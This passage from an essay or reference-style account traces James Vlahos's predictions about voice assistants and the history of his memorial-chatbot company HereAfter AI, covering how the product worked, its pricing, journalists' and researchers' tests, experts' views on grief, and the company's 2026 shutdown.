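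His warning about single answers has lasted better, although he was partly wrong about the cause. He thought voice would force companies to give one answer because nobody can listen to ten links. A chatbot on a screen has room for links but still usually gives one composed answer, because people like having the work done for them. They can ask it for the opposing view or open the sources it cites, which was hard to do with a smart speaker in 2019. But, as Vlahos argued, they have to suspect that another view exists before they ask for it.

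He also expected the public argument to shift from fake news to censorship. He told The Verge that a company that gives only one answer had better make sure it isn't junk, and that people would then ask why the company got to decide what was true. His prediction assumes that the company picks from existing answers. A generative chatbot can make a false statement that appears in no source, so false answers have persisted even though companies still control which answer people get.

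Vlahos was more accurate about personality. He predicted that companies would stop giving everybody the same assistant, and he saw that the obstacle was the labour of writing each character by hand. Language models have since removed that obstacle by letting users describe how they want an assistant to talk to them.

In the Consumer Reports article, he also called virtual immortality a business of the future, "potentially a huge one", and named two start-ups, Eternime and Everlife.ai, that were already trying it. He could imagine customers putting on goggles to meet a dead parent face to face, but said that was far more realism than he would ever want.

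## HereAfter AI, 2019 to 2026

Vlahos went into the virtual immortality business himself in 2019. His company, HereAfter (later HereAfter AI), made memorial chatbots, also called griefbots or deathbots, which represent a particular person after death. *James Vlahos of Hereafter AI Discusses Avatars That Preserve the Memories* calls him "the founder", but he had a partner, Sonia Talati. Karmel (2019), in *After Death, There Is the Bot*, described Talati as a former journalist. According to The Press Democrat's *Companies are creating 'limited immortality' with artificial intelligence*, she called herself a personal legacy consultant. Neither article explains how the two divided the work. By 2021 Vlahos was chief executive.

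Their first subject was Andrew Kaplan, a 78-year-old novelist who had been a war correspondent in his twenties and fought in the Six-Day War. A mutual acquaintance had told Vlahos that Kaplan was the most interesting person he knew. Kaplan's avatar, AndyBot, was supposed to answer his descendants' questions for hundreds of years, perhaps thousands. Vlahos explained the desire for such an avatar more modestly, saying that his mother had taken two years to remove his father's voice from the family answering machine and that other people had told him similar stories.

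Kaplan hoped for more than a way to pass on stories. His father had died long before, and he thought even five minutes of talking with him would have helped in bad times. A recording can preserve a story, but it can help with a problem that arose after the speaker died only by luck. Karmel reported that HereAfter meant to use AI and the recordings to let relatives converse fluently about things the dead person had never discussed. Seven months later, Vlahos told TNW that synthesizing new replies was deceptive. Karmel may have misunderstood the plan, or Vlahos may have changed his mind. The company went on to sell avatars that could play only what their owners had recorded.

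### How the product worked

At first, journalists trained by HereAfter interviewed each customer. The company then cut the answers into sections with titles such as "falling in love", as Kelly reported in *Alexa-style Chatbot Could Let People ‘Talk’ to Dead Relatives*. In November 2021, the company announced a version without a human interviewer (HereAfter AI, 2021).

The app's chatbot offered a customer prompts on topics such as childhood, work and love. She chose one and recorded a story, and she could add a photograph. An invited relative could later ask the app or a smart speaker a question, such as "What's your earliest memory?", and hear the story in the customer's own voice. The app also showed any photograph she had added.

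HereAfter AI used labels to match a relative's question to a recording. In Freethink's *Chatting with my own HereAfter*, Vlahos gave the example of a customer answering a prompt about a favourite college course, which the system had already marked as a possible reply to questions about college. Many recordings had several labels. A story about a roommate's wedding could be labelled college, friends and weddings, and come up in reply to a question about any of them. Software interpreted the relative's question and looked for matching labels, so relatives didn't have to guess the original prompt. The avatar was a scripted chatbot like Hello Barbie, except that the customer supplied both the lines and the voice.

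Freethink's reporter made an avatar to try this out and found the recording harder than expected. Some prompts did not apply, including one about a son, and others were painful. The app also had the reporter record small talk and lines to play when it had no answer, which the reporter enjoyed most because it felt like voice acting. The finished avatar failed to answer one question. When asked about childhood, it played a memory of armed military police at West Point as the Gulf War began, and hearing the story made the reporter remember more.

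HereAfter's program plays only real recordings, so any made-up stories would have to come from the customer. Some customers wanted to present a more flattering version of their lives. Vlahos told TNW that he had struggled with clients who wished to "sand off the rough edges", and advised them to keep some of the difficult details because the avatar would seem more real and more interesting. Kaplan agreed, telling Karmel that if people tried to look wonderful, their descendants would think "grandpa is bragging again" and stop listening.

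### What it cost

In 2021 customers could make an avatar for free, but sharing it cost at least $7.99 a month. HereAfter AI's App Store page later listed three plans at $3.99, $5.99 and $7.99, with one-time payments of $159.99 and $199.99 for the two larger plans. Each person recording memories needed a separate plan, so a gift for both parents meant buying two. Relatives could listen for free. DeepBrain AI, a South Korean company that filmed its customers for hours to make video avatars, charged far more, up to $50,000, according to MyJoyOnline's *The man who turned his dead father into a chatbot*.

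The most expensive one-time plan cost about as much as 25 months of the matching subscription, and HereAfter promised its buyers indefinite access at no further charge. To keep that promise, the company would have needed either very low running costs or a steady supply of new customers.

The company published no sales figures, and the early signs of demand are hard to interpret. Kelly reported that several hundred people had joined a waiting list, but joining was free and doesn't show how many would pay. Karmel relayed the company's statement that thousands had asked it to record their memories. The App Store page showed an average of 1.5 stars out of 5, but eight ratings are too few to judge the product by, and customers could also use it on the web without visiting the App Store.

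### A talk with living parents

The journalist Charlotte Jee tried the service with avatars of her parents, who were alive and well. She wrote in MIT Technology Review that the avatars sounded distant and tinny at first, then more and more like her parents (Jee, 2022, *Technology that lets us speak to our dead relatives has arrived*). They told her stories she had never heard, including one about the first time her father got drunk.

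A shortened version, Jee's *Talking dead*, includes the moment when the illusion worked best. She asked her father's avatar what the worst thing about him was, and it replied that he was a perfectionist who couldn't stand mess, which was a challenge when married to Jane, Jee's mother. Then it laughed, and for a moment Jee forgot that she wasn't talking to him. She still found the experience uncomfortable, and some of her friends physically recoiled when she described the article. But the thought of losing her parents without a trace won her over.

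WUNC (2024) pointed out that her parents' avatars could not squeeze her hand or give her present-day advice. They did offer life advice, but her parents had recorded it without knowing what would be troubling her when she asked. Her mother's avatar also asked how she was doing, though the program could do very little with the answer.

Each parent had talked to an interviewer for more than four hours. A customer who recorded alone with the app, a few minutes at a time, would probably have left a less detailed avatar. Jee's test is good evidence that the voices were affecting, but it is weak evidence of what they would do for someone in mourning, because she could still phone her parents.

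### Recorded words and invented ones

Vlahos defended the limit on ethical grounds. In *The rise of 'grief tech'*, he told Bryce (2023) that "We can't have the AI making stuff up", because relatives could later find the result "horrible and deceptive". He objected to bots built from social media posts, much as he had to those built from text messages, because posts preserved only "very specific shards" of a person. Unlike Roman Mazurenko, HereAfter's customers agreed to be interviewed and chose who could listen.

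According to a September 2025 copy of its FAQ, HereAfter AI made an exception for good life-story recordings that somebody else had made, and offered to build custom versions from them. A family could presumably have ordered one for a relative who had agreed to an interview but never to an avatar. John Vlahos was in roughly this position until his son showed him the Dadbot.

Using only recordings was a stricter rule than Vlahos had followed for the Dadbot, whose text he partly wrote himself. It meant that no avatar could invent a marriage or express an opinion its owner never held. But a true statement could still mislead if it answered the wrong question. Suppose a daughter asks her dead mother's avatar, "Did you forgive me?" and the software plays a story about an uncle because it is labeled "forgiveness." The daughter may think her mother is talking about her.

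By March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Vlahos hoped to add a large language model to make the avatars better at conversation. He told Bryce that it would use only what the customer had supplied and nothing from the internet. That restriction would have removed one source of error, but a model that composes sentences can still merge two stories or give a man a motive he never mentioned, even when all its facts come from him. If Vlahos meant the model to speak for the dead rather than just find the right recording, it would have crossed the line he drew in 2020. There is no sign that HereAfter released such a feature.

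### Two researchers and four services

In *Synthetic afterlives* (2025), Jenny Kidd of Cardiff University and Eva Nieto McAvoy of King's College London compared HereAfter with services that did invent speech. They used the walkthrough method, in which researchers sign up for a product as customers would and note how its screens and prompts steer them. They spent about two days on each of four services. They recorded 20 memories each for HereAfter and for Almaya, which organises videos in a similar way. They gave their own WhatsApp messages and emails to Séance AI, which uses the language model GPT-4 to stage a chat with a dead person. They gave the same material, plus long voice notes, to You, Only Virtual, whose avatars also generate new replies.

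The generative services did badly. The researchers described one of themselves to You, Only Virtual as funny, kind and devoted to family, and the avatar kept repeating the description. The intended listener called one of its voices "too posh". Séance AI asked how the dead person had died, then avoided the subject or used emojis when discussing a drowning. Sometimes a system invented a memory, which supports Vlahos's main worry. The researchers ran their tests in the autumn of 2024, and newer models would probably repeat themselves less, but better writing would make invented memories harder to spot.

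HereAfter used AI to organise and find recordings "without generating new material". *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* (Nieto McAvoy, 2025) describes the archive-like tools as calmer to use. HereAfter let the researchers choose and edit their stories, but its ready-made categories restricted what they could express. The researchers also noticed themselves changing their tone to suit the loved ones they imagined listening, and they found the memories in both archives "too flat, too rigid, too tame".

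Kidd and Nieto McAvoy concluded that such companies turn remembrance into a commercial product and that the bots' apparent agency is deceptive. The first point applies to HereAfter, which charged a monthly fee. The second fits it less well, since their examples of deception come mostly from services that generate speech. They used their own data to avoid the risk of harming grieving people, so nobody in the study was mourning the person the bot represented. They acknowledged that their own reservations and their research purpose may be partly why they felt so little connection.

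### Closure and its opposite

Vlahos thought technology could keep memories from fading, but he never promised that an avatar would cure grief. "I still really, really miss my dad," he told Freethink, and he thought no technology could or should remove that pain. In Afterall's *Could Artificial Intelligence Let You ‘Talk’ to the Dead?*, he called the avatars "the opposite of closure" and compared them to a card trick, which still affects people who know it is a trick.

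Theo Priestley, a technology marketer, told Kelly that prolonging or removing grief was "just morally wrong". His objection assumes that the avatars do one or the other, which is disputed. According to Karmel, the grief expert David Kessler expected the avatars to help some people and seriously harm others. Laverne Antrobus, a psychologist, advised mourners to wait until they felt "quite solid", because grief can return suddenly and hearing a dead person's voice might be very disorienting.

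Kirsten Smith, a clinical research fellow at Oxford, told Bryce that several studies link "proximity seeking", behaviour meant to restore closeness with the dead, to poorer mental health. It may keep people from accepting the death or forming new relationships. "The opposite of closure" sounds very much like the behaviour she described. But the link doesn't show which came first, and people who are coping badly may simply seek more contact. Smith thought the risk of mementos, digital or otherwise, depended on how often and how intensely people used them. She did not condemn them, and she wanted controlled studies.

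By her measure, HereAfter's dullness may have made it safer, because a relative would eventually have heard all the stories, while a generative bot can always produce more. The same limit would have made HereAfter less useful for therapy. Scientific American reported that Anna Xygkou of the University of Kent and a fellow researcher imagine patients working through their feelings with an AI ghost, then taking what they learn to a human therapist. A patient with an old grievance would need the ghost to respond to it, and HereAfter's could not unless the person it represented had recorded something on the subject. Vlahos told Bryce that he didn't think moving on "should mean you have to forget someone". Smith would probably agree, but people can remember a dead parent without asking a bot questions every night. No controlled study of HereAfter's users has shown how they fared.

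### The shutdown

In 2019, Paula Kiel, who was writing a doctorate on death at the London School of Economics, asked whether companies would erase people because their families had stopped paying. HereAfter answered that a relative could take over the subscription, or the customer could pay once at the start. Neither arrangement helped if the company failed. For that case, HereAfter promised in the September 2025 copy of its answers to give "every customer the opportunity to download their life story recordings".

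HereAfter AI was still selling gift memberships on 27 October 2025, under the heading "A lifetime of stories, shared forever". By 28 July 2026, the company had announced on its home page that it was shutting down and told account holders to email if they wanted their recordings. The page still had a "Try for free" button just below the notice. The notice gave no reason or date for the shutdown, and neither appears to be public. Another company in the field, StoryFile, which plays recorded video answers, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024. Fortune (2024) listed it among the best-known start-ups of this kind.

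The offer roughly keeps the promise, and it is more generous than the old terms, under which only customers on the most expensive plan could ask for audio files. But customers have to learn of the closure and write in, and the notice contains no deadline and nothing about refunds for those who paid once for permanent access. It also leaves unclear whether a listener can ask for the recordings of an account holder who has died, which is a serious omission for a company that sold memories to be heard after death.

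Families who write in will get the voice recordings but no way to ask them questions, which is the problem Vlahos built the Dadbot to solve. The recordings are at least divided into short stories.

No dated source confirms Vlahos's position in 2026. Bryce still described him as HereAfter's chief executive in March 2023. Afterall's undated article calls him Director of Conversational AI at Embodied, a robotics company, and refers to his role at HereAfter in the past tense.
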